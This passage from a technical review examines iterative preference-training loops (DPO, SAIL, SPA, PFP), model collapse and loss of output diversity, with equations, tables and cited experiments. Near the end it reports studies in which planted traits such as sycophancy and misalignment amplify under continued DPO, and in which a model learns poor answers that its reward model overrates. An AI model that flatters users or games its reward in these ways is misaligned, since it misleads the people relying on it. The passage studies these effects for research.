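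The disagreement matters less for bootstrapping than it seems. Qi and colleagues select from datasets labelled by people or other models, where a small margin can mean the label contains something new. When a model labels its own pairs, a small margin means the label is nearly random. *DeDPO* (2026), a method for image models, also ignores self-labelled pairs when the preference is close to 50 percent. Pairs with large margins are therefore the safer choice for self-labelled data, but they mostly repeat preferences the model has already learned.

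### The same loop for images

*SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The seed is 50,000 human-labelled pairs, about 6 percent of the Pick-a-Pic dataset. Later rounds each use 10,000 to 20,000 new prompts from the same dataset.

A diffusion model doesn't give a simple probability for an image, so SAIL estimates the implicit reward from errors in noise prediction. It adds random noise ε to an image and compares how well the trained model and the reference model predict that noise:

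$$r \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta \rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}} \rVert^2\Big)$$

An image scores well if the trained model's prediction for it is more accurate than the reference model's. SAIL averages this score over ten draws of noise, scores eight images for each prompt, and pairs the best with the worst. Like DICE, it mixes seed pairs back into the training data every round.

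On ImageReward, a model trained on human comparisons of images, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.07 after seed training and 0.23 after three rounds. Training on all of the roughly 800,000 labelled pairs gave 0.21. On PickScore, another automatic measure of human preference, the model trained on all the labels still scored slightly higher, at 21.07 compared with 21.00. When He and colleagues started the loop from that model instead, two rounds raised its ImageReward score from 0.21 to 0.43. As with SPA, starting with more labels led to a better final result.

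Removing the seed pairs from the second round lowered ImageReward from 0.173 to 0.156, still above the first round's 0.114. The loss of variety in the images may be more serious. He and colleagues report that, without seed pairs, the model overfitted to pairs it was already confident about, became less accurate at labelling, and generated increasingly similar images from different random noise. This is a direct observation of response diversity falling in a loop that uses implicit rewards, and it suggests that replaying seed pairs can slow the decline. But the paper gives no diversity score, so the size of the effect is unknown, and image models may not behave like language models in this respect.

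## Why repeated sampling and repeated selection reduce variety

Two processes could explain why SAIL's images grew more alike without its seed pairs. Each round trains on a finite number of samples, so rare kinds of answer can drop out by chance. Each round also favors answers with higher scores, so even common kinds become rarer if they score slightly lower. Mathematical theory exists for both processes, though most of it concerns systems simpler than a language model trained with DPO.

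### Losing rare answers by chance

Suppose a model writes 1 percent of its answers in verse. The chance that 100 samples include no verse is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. If a new model copies the frequencies in those samples exactly, it will never reply in verse, and neither will any later model trained on its output. If the samples happen to include two replies in verse, the share doubles to 2 percent. Such gains keep the average share across many runs at 1 percent, but in any one run the share can still fall to zero in a later round.

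Common kinds of answer drift in the same way, but slowly. One measure of variety is the probability that two randomly drawn answers are of different kinds. With *n* samples per round, each round multiplies this probability by 1 − 1/*n* on average. After 100 rounds, 37 percent of the original probability remains if *n* is 100, and 99 percent if *n* is 10,000.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long a rare kind is likely to last. If it appears λ times in the original data, and every round draws as many samples as the original data contained, then

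$$P(\text{still present after } k \text{ rounds}) \ge 1 - e^{-\lambda/k}$$

A kind that appears 20 times has at least a 99.9 percent chance of lasting three rounds, but that lower bound falls to 28 percent for a kind that appears once. Most bootstrapping loops run for three to five rounds, so chance alone should remove little except the rarest material. Language models also generalize from their training data instead of copying its frequencies exactly, and they retain much of what they learned in pretraining, so a model can still produce an answer that is missing from one batch.

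The number of samples per prompt is a tighter limit. SPA draws two answers to each prompt and DICE draws 16. A kind of answer with a 1 percent share has a 2 percent chance of appearing among two samples and a 15 percent chance among 16. If it makes sense only for that prompt, the loop will usually never sample it and so can't label it. A general style such as verse is less likely to be missed, because thousands of other prompts can produce examples.

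### Replacing data and accumulating it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, popularized the term "model collapse" for this loss of rare cases. Early in the collapse, a model loses the rare cases. Later, its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They had it generate a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Later models still learned part of the task but predicted real Wikipedia text less well. When every generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

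The models in this experiment generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing them at random. Some of the lost variety may therefore come from favoring likely text, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of sampling.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that developers usually add new data to old data instead of replacing it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and had each model write a new dataset of the same size for training the next. Error on held-out stories rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to them. The larger dataset does not fully explain the difference, since models trained on equally large but purely synthetic datasets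 still got worse, though more slowly.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment were synthetic. Keeping the starting set still protected the models, which is relevant to bootstrapping because GPT-4 often labelled the seed set.

A proof for linear regression shows why accumulation helps. Each generation fits labels that the previous one produced, with fresh noise added. If new data replace old data, each generation adds one unit of error, so ten generations add ten units. If data accumulate, generation *i* adds at most 1/*i*² units, because the new labels are a shrinking part of the whole. Ten generations then add at most 1.55 units, and the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If the dataset grows but is purely synthetic, generation *i* adds about 1/*i* units, so the total is about 2.9 units after ten generations and grows without limit.

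Variety can be lost even when error stays limited. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on photographs of faces. With accumulated data, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that accumulated data can contain so much synthetic data that the final model performs worse than one trained only on real data.

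Most preference loops train each round on newly generated pairs, which is closer to replacing earlier data than accumulating it. However, they continue from the previous model's weights, which retain some effect of the earlier data. A loop with experience replay, such as DICE, partly accumulates data.

In *Lecture 7* of his course, Lambert calls model collapse an outdated worry. He argues that it mostly affects unfiltered loops in which a single model trains on its own output. Developers avoid it by mixing in human data, using several different teacher models, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. This fairly describes large-scale training with synthetic data, but a loop that starts from a fixed seed set has only one model and no new human data. It depends mainly on filtering to avoid collapse, and filtering for quality is a form of selection that can itself reduce variety.

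### How small preferences compound

Selection narrows a model's answers even with unlimited samples. Suppose every round uses the previous round's model as its reference, and the reward never changes. By DPO's exact solution, each round then multiplies the previous model's probabilities by e^(*r*/β) and rescales them to add up to one, so after *T* rounds the starting model π₀ has become

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_T(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{T\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

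The odds between two answers therefore change by a factor of e^(*T*Δ*r*/β), where Δ*r* is the difference in their rewards. For example, let a model give three kinds of answer, A, B and C, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and let β be 0.5. The effective number of kinds is the exponential of the entropy:

| Rounds | A | B | C | Effective number of kinds | Average reward |
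|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.80 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.035 | 2.15 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.075 | 0 | 1.31 | 0.99 |

Losing C is an improvement because it is clearly worse. But A and B are almost equally good: by the Bradley-Terry formula, people would prefer A to B only 52.5 percent of the time. Ten rounds still change the odds between them from 5:3 to about 12:1. The first round brings most of the gain in reward. The other nine add only 0.06 but remove more variety than the first did, so running a loop longer can remove much variety for little improvement.

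Two answers with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other, however many rounds there are, so selection alone removes no variety among answers that the labels treat as equal. Small label errors matter because they turn these ties into slight preferences. If the reward differs between rounds, the exponent contains the sum of all the rewards instead of *T* times one reward. Independent random errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of *T*, while a constant bias, such as a judge's preference for one style, grows in proportion to *T*. After nine rounds, the typical random error has tripled and the bias has grown ninefold.

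A fixed reference model stops this drift. If every round starts from π₀ and the reward stays the same, the solution is always π₀e^(*r*/β), and the shares stay at the values in the table's second row. But a fixed reference doesn't protect variety completely. With β at 0.1 instead of 0.5, a single round gives A 82 percent and B 18 percent, the same shares that five rounds at 0.5 give without a fixed reference.

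The calculation assumes that training reaches the exact optimum every round, that the pairs compare all kinds of answers, and that the labels are random draws with Bradley-Terry probabilities. In most real loops, the judge always marks the higher-scoring answer as chosen. The DPO loss for each pair then has no finite optimum and keeps falling as the model's preference for the chosen answer approaches 100 percent. Developers stop training long before that, so real loops can drift faster or slower than the formula predicts.

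### When the model's own preferences supply the labels

The reward also changes if the labels come from the model. SPA measures the implicit reward against the initial model but trains against the previous round's. An idealized version of that arrangement is simple enough to solve. Let *h* be the log-ratio of the current model to the initial one:

$$h_t(y) = \log \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

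The implicit reward of an answer is β*h*_t. If the labels are random draws with the probabilities that this reward implies, a perfect fit to them recovers the same reward. Using it to update the current model gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta h_t(y)/\beta} = \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{h_t(y)}$$

So *h*_(t+1) is 2*h*_t, plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Each round doubles the log-ratio to the initial model, apart from that constant, and β cancels out.

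Suppose training on the seed raises the odds of answer A over answer B by 10 percent. Each round then doubles the logarithm of the total change, so the odds rise by a factor of 1.1^8, or about 2.1, after three rounds and 1.1^64, or about 450, after six. If a fixed reward instead raised the odds by 10 percent each round, the factor after six rounds would be only 1.9, counting the seed training. The labels in this calculation add no new information, so the loop only amplifies the effects of the seed training, including accidental ones.

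If the initial model were also the training reference, the next model would be proportional to π₀e^(*h*_t), which is the current model. A fixed reference would therefore stop both the drift and all learning. Any improvement in a real loop with a fixed reference has to come from something the calculation leaves out, such as generalization from one prompt to another.

The result requires unlimited pairs covering every answer, exact training, and the same β for labelling and training. SPA meets only the last of these conditions. It also uses different prompts each round and always marks the answer with the higher implicit reward as chosen, instead of drawing labels at random. The doubling occurs in the idealized loop, and Kim and colleagues did not measure anything like it in SPA.

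### What researchers have proved about curated data

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyze selection without DPO. A model generates *K* candidates, a user picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the picked samples. Image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures per request, produce data in this way. The user picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^*r*, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. One round multiplies the share of each sample *x* by

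$$H(x) = K\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w(x)}{w(x) + w(x_1) + \dots + w(x_{K-1})}\right], \qquad w = e^{r}$$

where *x*_1 to *x*_(*K*−1) are the other candidates. The multiplier is always below *K*, so choosing between two candidates can at most double a sample's share. With the shares and rewards from the earlier example, one round with two candidates gives about 55, 32 and 13 percent. A very large number of candidates gives 59, 32 and 9 percent. In that limit, *t* rounds are equivalent to RLHF with β equal to 1/*t*, which is the formula for repeated rounds with β at 1.

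Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop converges to the starting distribution restricted to the samples with the highest reward, so variety survives only among those samples. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution and learns it exactly, the reward is fixed and bounded, and the starting model gives the best samples some probability. They also show that each round raises the average of e^*r*, where *r* is the reward, by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^*r*. The guaranteed improvement therefore shrinks as the samples' rewards become more similar.

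Mixing in reference data changes the outcome. For every unit of reference data, let the next model train on λ units of curated data:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\, p_t(x)\, H(x)$$

The curated term cannot be negative, so a sample's share never falls below 1/(1+λ) of its share in the reference data. With equal amounts of curated and reference data, a kind of sample that makes up 1 percent of the reference data always keeps at least half a percent. Another theorem limits the KL divergence from the reference distribution to −log(1 − λ(*K* − 1)) if λ is below 1/(*K* − 1). Curated data must therefore make up less than 1/*K* of the mix, which is under half with two candidates and under about 6 percent with 16. The average of e^*r* still ends up higher than at the start.

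The reference data can be real data or samples from the starting model. A developer with no more human data could therefore save answers the model generates before the first round and reuse them as reference data.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In each round, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the model moved toward producing only airplanes over ten rounds. A second reward, the classifier's confidence in whichever class it considered most likely, favors no class by design. The class shares still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. When they mixed one part curated data with two parts real data, the shares stayed roughly even and the reward still rose.

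*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data was not enough protection when someone deliberately manipulated the selection.

The concentration on top-reward answers probably carries over from this setting to a DPO loop that resets its reference model, since the exact solution has the same form. The protection from reference data may not carry over. Imitation training copies the frequencies in its data, so adding a kind of sample guarantees it a share of the output. DPO learns from the differences between chosen and rejected answers, so adding seed pairs changes the preferences it learns but doesn't guarantee any answer a minimum share. The theory also treats all outputs as one distribution, while a language model has a separate distribution for each prompt and generalizes across prompts.

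### Two curators and several rewards

The theory of Ferbach and colleagues has a single reward. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) adds a second selector. The Owner, who develops the model, picks outputs for training. The Public then picks among the new model's outputs, and these picks join the data for later rounds. If the two share some or all of their favorite outputs, only the shared ones survive. If they share none, only the Owner's favorites survive, and the Public decides which ones.

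The paper's main theorem is an impossibility result. If the Owner's and the Public's favorites differ, the loop cannot have all three of these properties:

- **Full coverage:** outputs that only one of them favors keep some share for both the Owner and the Public.
- **Symmetric influence:** swapping their preferences leaves the final distribution unchanged.
- **Independence from the start:** every starting distribution that includes all outputs leads to the same result.

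Suppose, for simplicity, that both selections multiply the outputs' shares with equal strength each round. Their rewards then add up, and the output with the highest total eventually replaces the others. If the Owner gives two outputs rewards of 1 and 0 and the Public gives them 0 and 1, the totals tie, so both outputs keep their starting shares and neither selector has an advantage. Any difference in the totals would eventually eliminate one of the outputs. The order of selection makes no difference in this simplified case, so the Owner's advantage in the paper comes from training the model directly on the Owner's picks.

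The proof assumes fixed rewards, Bradley-Terry choices, exact retraining, and synthetic data that eventually far outnumber the original data. The test on text used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with sentence length as the only preference, so it gives no information about variety in content. When both selectors favored four-word sentences, the average length converged to four words within ten rounds. The results for conflicting preferences are harder to interpret because the paper gives two different sets of target lengths for them.

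The same four researchers reach a more hopeful result with a different rule. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, choose a reward at random for every selection, using reward 1 with probability *q* and reward 2 otherwise. With many candidates, a round gives

$$\frac{p_{t+1}(x)}{p_t(x)} = \frac{q}{Z_1}\,e^{r_1(x)} + \frac{1-q}{Z_2}\,e^{r_2(x)}$$

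where *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are the current averages of e^*r*₁ and e^*r*₂. An output now needs to do well under only one reward, whereas two selections in sequence require it to survive both. The rule also helps outputs that have become rare. If few current outputs do well under reward 2, *Z*₂ is small, and those few get a large boost.

Suppose answer A has a 90 percent share and answer B has 10 percent. Reward 1 favors A by 3 points, reward 2 favors B by 3 points, and *q* is one half. A's share falls to 65 percent after one round and 53 percent after two, then settles at 50 percent. If a judge instead averaged the two rewards into a single score, A and B would tie and stay at 90 and 10 percent.

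Many preference datasets and judges combine their criteria. The judge in the self-rewarding loop, for example, adds the points for its five criteria into a single score, which counts as one reward in this theory. Scoring several qualities therefore does not protect variety unless different qualities determine which response is preferred in different pairs.

This example also meets all three conditions of the impossibility theorem. It keeps both answers, treats both rewards alike, and reaches the same result from any start that includes A and B. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati and colleagues word the theorem as if it covered every repeated selection process based on Bradley-Terry choices, but the theorem seems to apply only when the selectors act in sequence.

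The proof that variety survives requires the outputs favored by each reward to be clearly different and present at the start. It also requires every other output to lose share each round, which rules out good compromises. In the example, a third answer that scores less than about 0.64 points below the favorite under both rewards would displace both A and B. In the researchers' simulations, moving the two favorites closer together similarly made the model settle on a compromise.

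Their experiments on CIFAR-10 only partly support the theory. They measured the entropy of the ten classes' shares, which has a maximum of 2.30. Entropy rose from 0.03 with one preferred class to 1.10 with two equally weighted ones and 1.69 with five. But with a 30–70 split between two preferences, it was only 0.04, so the model had almost completely lost the less common one. If that preference had kept the 30 percent share that the theory predicts for well-separated favorites, entropy would have been at least 0.61. A test with GPT-2 again varied only the preferred length, and lengths stayed more varied when the two target lengths were further apart. Like the work of Ferbach and colleagues, these experiments train models to imitate selected samples and do not use DPO.

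### Interacting models and changing preferences

Models increasingly train on one another's output as well as their own. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that train on a mixture of real data, synthetic data and human-selected synthetic data, some of it from the other model. If the share of real data is large enough, both models converge to a single stable point. But a larger share of human-selected data can lower a model's average reward at that point, because a change in one model alters the other's training data, and the other's output then feeds the change back in a different form.

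Zhang and colleagues give a worked example with a text model and an image model, in which more selection lowers the text model's reward. With the numbers they chose, however, repeated training would overshoot by more each time and never reach the stable point. Their separate simulation is more convincing. When the two models depended strongly on each other, more selection for one lowered the other's reward. The proofs also assume that the loss is strongly convex and so has a single lowest point, which is not true of a neural network's loss. They report that their conclusions held in tests with image generators and with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They measured reward rather than variety, so the work bears mainly on whether such systems stabilize.

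Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study what happens when the people who select a model's outputs gradually come to prefer what it already produces. When training uses only selected synthetic data, any output can take over completely if it starts with a large enough advantage. On CIFAR-10, an initial preference for airplanes raised their share from about 10 percent to more than 95 percent in 20 rounds, and an initial preference for cats did the same for cats. When 90 percent of each batch was real data with equal class shares, both runs stayed close to an even distribution.

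The theorem behind this guarantees a single outcome only if the synthetic share η is small enough:

$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2 + e^{2\tau}), \quad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

Here τ measures how strongly people favor the outputs they like best. The theorem requires the synthetic share to be below one sixth even when τ is close to zero, below 0.3 percent at τ = 1, and below one part in ten billion at τ = 5, the value used in the experiments. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that these constants describe the worst case. Their experiments succeeded with far more synthetic data than the theorem allows, so the theorem does not explain the stability they observed.

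They also tested reference data chosen to protect four of the classes. A mix with 33 percent of this data kept each of the four above the 8 percent target, while evenly distributed reference data did not, even when it made up 50 percent of the mix. The content of the reference data can therefore matter as much as the amount.

A judge that shares its weights with the model resembles these changing preferences, because its standards also change with the model's output. But the theory again assumes imitation training, and it represents preferences as a list of weights on an output's features. A prompted judge could change in more complicated ways.

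Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study a feedback loop closer to language-model practice. Developers retrain a reward model on the language model's latest answers, so the language model influences its own future rewards. Standard training ignores this influence. The language model then learns to give poor answers that the reward model overrates, and feedback on those answers reinforces the reward model's errors. Gauthier and colleagues added a penalty for influencing the reward model in this way, and this prevented the problem in simulations and in a test with Llama-3.2-1B. Their loop uses a separate reward model instead of DPO. The failure they describe is a loss of quality, which could occur with or without a loss of variety.

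## How variety changes over rounds of preference training

Theory predicts that each round of a loop removes some variety. Supervised training and the first pass of preference training have already made the model's answers less varied before the loop begins, so researchers need to know how varied the answers were at that point to see how much variety real loops remove.

### What a single pass removes

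*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an early systematic comparison of 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models trained with RLHF and models trained only to imitate example answers. In a sample of 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, RLHF substantially reduced variety among answers to the same prompt. On some measures, answers to different prompts also became more alike.

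That loss occurred in summarizing Reddit posts and may not generalize. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that answers can also be too varied, depending on the model and dataset.

Work on newer models mostly confirms the loss of diversity. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 through its training stages. It measured diversity by how well a separate base model could predict one answer given nine others to the same prompt, with a discount for incoherent text. Diversity fell after supervised training, then after DPO, and again after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

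Karouzos and colleagues measured how much each stage contributed in Olmo 3. Its Think and Instruct versions go through the same three stages with different data. The table gives the change in mean pairwise distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value, averaged over 15 tasks:

| Version | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
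| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

In both versions, most of the loss came before preference training. Think learned from the reasoning of two teacher models, so DPO had little diversity left to remove. Instruct started from Think's supervised model and then trained on answers from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40 percent of the lost diversity. Broader outside data can therefore restore variety, but a loop with a fixed seed set has no such source. Both versions used at least 200,000 preference pairs, so the DPO figures are not estimates for a small seed set.

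Models whose output has narrowed can still produce rare answers, but they seldom do. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1.1 million poems from 16 models with downloadable weights. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 percent of its poems. The most common 1 percent of rhyming pairs accounted for 31 to 50 percent of the rhymes, compared with 12 percent in a much smaller collection of published human poems. Yet even the model with the fewest different rhyming pairs used nearly 10,000 of them. The study used finished models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

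### What further rounds remove

The most direct measurements of how much variety is lost per round come from tasks with checkable answers. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, started with supervised training on a dataset's own solutions, then ran repeated rounds of DPO, supervised training, or an alternation of the two, using the same prompts throughout. Each DPO pair combined a correct and an incorrect answer sampled from the model, so the labels came from the dataset rather than a judge.

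With Mistral-7B, repeated DPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 61.8 percent after the first stage to a peak of 71.0 percent. Over the rounds, the model's solutions became less varied in wording, meaning and equations. This happened with all three kinds of training and among both correct and incorrect answers, so the removal of mistakes was not the only cause. Repeated DPO kept slightly more variety in meaning than repeated supervised training.

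Wu and colleagues also looked at the problems that the first model had missed and later models solved. Given up to 64 tries, the first model solved nearly all of them. The later rounds had mainly made the model more reliable at giving correct answers it could already produce.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) reports results that seem to conflict with those of Wu and colleagues on whether correct labels prevent the loss. In repeated training of Qwen-1.5-7B on GSM8K, pass@N did not fall when the labels came from the true answers. It fell when the larger Qwen-1.5-72B judged the answers, because the judge accepted some wrong ones and the model concentrated on them. However, pass@N does not measure variety among correct solutions, which Wu and colleagues did measure. Correct labels may therefore protect a model's ability to find a right answer without protecting the variety of its solutions.

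The loss of diversity seems to build up over rounds. When Qin and colleagues compared an ordinary loop with DIVE, which selects pairs for variety, the difference in diversity grew as the rounds continued. But *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) found that supervised training on a model's own filtered answers increased diversity on GSM8K, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reduced it. Its measures include the number of different final answers. Each problem has only one correct answer, so some of the extra diversity must be wrong answers. The study didn't test DPO.

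### How a seed's mix of preferences drifts

Mathematics results give little information about preferences such as tone or conciseness. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, tracked these preferences over several rounds and proposed Preference Feature Preservation (PFP) to hold them steady. Most of the team had also worked on SPA.

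The PFP experiments started with 10,000 seed pairs from UltraFeedback and a Mistral-7B model that had no preference training. After DPO on the seed pairs, training continued for four rounds, each with 5,000 new prompts. The experiments compared PFP with SPA, which labels pairs with the implicit reward, and with iterative DPO, which here used PairRM, a separate reward model.

To describe preferences, they defined five dimensions with five features each:

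| Dimension | Features |
|---|---|
| Style | Clarity, conciseness, format, vividness, consistency |
| Tone | Formal, authoritative, sophisticated, engaging, familiar |
| Harmlessness | Sensitivity, safety, accuracy, morality, trustworthiness |
| User's background knowledge | Basic, novice, intermediate, advanced, expert |
| Informativeness | Relevance, practicality, depth, creativity, efficiency |

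For each seed pair, GPT-4o read both answers and inferred which feature in each dimension probably explained the choice. The seed was already lopsided, with depth accounting for 65 percent of the informativeness labels and format for 36 percent of the style labels.

After each round, the researchers used GPT-4o to infer which features the model's answers to the AlpacaEval prompts seemed to emphasize. They then calculated the KL divergence between the distribution of these features and the distribution in the seed-trained model's answers. The divergence grew over the rounds under SPA and iterative DPO, but the distribution changed only slightly under PFP.

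This is good evidence of drift, but KL divergence alone cannot show whether the mix narrowed. The comparison also starts from the seed-trained model's answers, so it leaves out any distortion from seed training. GPT-4o inferred these features from single answers, while the seed's features came from comparing two.

A second test used Anthropic-HHH, a set of answer pairs with human labels for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Kim and colleagues measured how often the implicit reward ranked the better answer first, using the seed-trained model as the reference so that the score reflected only what the later rounds changed. Accuracy on honesty and harmlessness fell under both SPA and iterative DPO. After four rounds, SPA's average over the whole test was 43.7 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The later rounds had therefore, on balance, shifted the model toward answers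 that people considered worse.

However, a ranking test doesn't show what a model will write. *ECHO* (2026), which covered 17 families of base models, found that preference training can ruin a model's generated text while its accuracy at ranking unseen pairs stays high. Across its runs, models that ranked more accurately tended to get worse ratings from an outside judge. The Anthropic-HHH results are therefore direct evidence of the model's preferences but only indirect evidence of how harmless or honest its answers are.

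### Holding the mix steady

PFP assigns features to every new prompt so that their overall shares match the seed's:

1. Train five small classifiers on the seed, one for each dimension, to predict the preferred feature from the prompt alone.
2. Predict features for the round's new prompts, and adjust the predictions until their average matches the seed's proportions.
3. Have GPT-4o turn each prompt's features into two system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's request.
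4. Sample one answer under each system prompt, label the pair with SPA's implicit reward and train with DPO.

The adjustment in step 2 solves an optimization problem for each dimension. If *q*_φ(*x*) is the classifier's list of probabilities for prompt *x*, *X* is the round's set of prompts and *P* is the list of the seed's shares, PFP looks for new probabilities *q* that satisfy

$$\min_q \; \mathrm{CE}(q_\phi, q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} q(x) = P$$

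where CE is the cross-entropy, which here keeps the new probabilities close to the classifier's. Without this step, the classifiers would exaggerate the seed's most common features. They raised depth from 65 to 82 percent, and the adjustment brought it down to 61. The classifiers are also not very accurate. The one for informativeness was right 69 percent of the time, hardly better than always guessing depth.

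The two system prompts make the answers different enough to compare. PFP's length-controlled win rate was 10.8 percent with one system prompt and 12.3 percent with two. It reached 15.2 percent when the researchers also made the two prompts more alike each round, which gradually made the comparisons harder.

The results for Mistral-7B were as follows:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Average answer length (characters) | MT-Bench |
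|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 7.58 | 901 | 6.34 |
| DPO on the seed | 9.93 | 1,409 | 6.34 |
| DPO on the seed, with system prompts | 9.27 | 1,135 | 6.61 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 13.13 | 1,709 | 6.53 |
| SPA, four rounds | 14.23 | 2,412 | 6.56 |
| PFP, four rounds | 15.24 | 1,187 | 6.88 |

On Anthropic-HHH, PFP's accuracy rose over the rounds from 47 to 73 percent on harmlessness and from 63 to 81 percent on honesty. Its advantage over SPA is much clearer here than in win rate. Over three repetitions, PFP's win rate averaged 14.6 and SPA's 13.2, but PFP's lowest result was no better than SPA's highest. After two rounds with new prompts from a different dataset, PFP and SPA had almost equal win rates, 12.5 and 12.2, but their Anthropic-HHH averages were 76 and 35 percent.

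Preserving the seed's mix accounts for only part of the benefit. When the researchers assigned features at random but kept the system prompts, answers averaged 1,211 characters, almost as short as under the full method, but the win rate was only 11.6. Matching the seed's proportions more strictly also lowered the win rate, to 12.3, probably because it assigned unsuitable features to more prompts. PFP also uses GPT-4o to write system prompts in every round, outside help that SPA doesn't have.

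Answer length can roughly separate the effect of seed training from that of the later rounds. DPO on the seed data added 508 characters. Iterative DPO then added only 9 in its first round and 300 over all four, so most of the lengthening came from seed training. SPA added about 1,000 characters over four rounds, twice as many as seed training. The later rounds can therefore lengthen answers less or more than seed training does, depending on how pairs are labeled. Length doesn't measure diversity, though, and the same comparison could give a different result for variety in meaning.

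PFP also preserves any flaws in the seed's mix. If no seed preference is based on creativity, its share in *P* is zero, so the constraint in step 2 sets its probability to zero for every new prompt. Only 11 percent of the seed's labels for background knowledge were "novice", so a service used mainly by beginners would keep a mix that suits them poorly. Qualities outside the 25 features, such as humor, could still disappear unnoticed. The seed comes from UltraFeedback, so PFP preserves GPT-4's preferences, as labeled by GPT-4o.

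### Whether planted traits grow

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait planted in the first model becomes stronger every round, as it should if small biases always grow in a loop. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. In each experiment, the researchers trained a model to show one of seven traits, including superstitious optimism, mystical bliss, sycophancy and misanthropy. They then trained the next model on its outputs and repeated the process. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly the answers to 12 questions showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

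In supervised training, traits usually stayed level or faded. When models trained on documents written by their predecessors, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs. In chat training, optimism grew in some runs with 24 seed examples but faded almost completely with 26. When the researchers repeated the settings in which traits had grown, retraining the first model each time, traits grew again in only 1 of 170 runs.

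DPO gave different results. The researchers planted each trait in Qwen3-4B-Instruct with 100 preference pairs, then trained it in rounds of 40 to 160 pairs. In each round, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, which lacked the trait. When each round continued from the previous round's model, optimism grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per round. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. When each round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly did not grow.

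The study's overall finding that amplification is uncommon therefore doesn't apply to continued DPO, which most bootstrapping loops use. However, the study's labels are more one-sided than those in a typical loop, because they always favor the latest model over the original, as if users preferred every update. In a self-labelling loop, both answers come from the same model, and either can win. Optimism still grew in a variant where the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back, so the growth doesn't depend on the large gap between the latest model and the original.

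Restarting may work only because each round of training is short. Let *h* be the log-ratio of the latest model to the original, as in the earlier calculation for SPA. The chosen answers are samples from the latest model and the rejected ones are samples from the original, so a perfect DPO fit makes the implicit reward equal to *h*, apart from a constant. The next model's log-ratio to the original is then

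$$h_{\text{restart}} = \frac{h}{\beta}, \qquad h_{\text{continue}} = h + \frac{h}{\beta}$$

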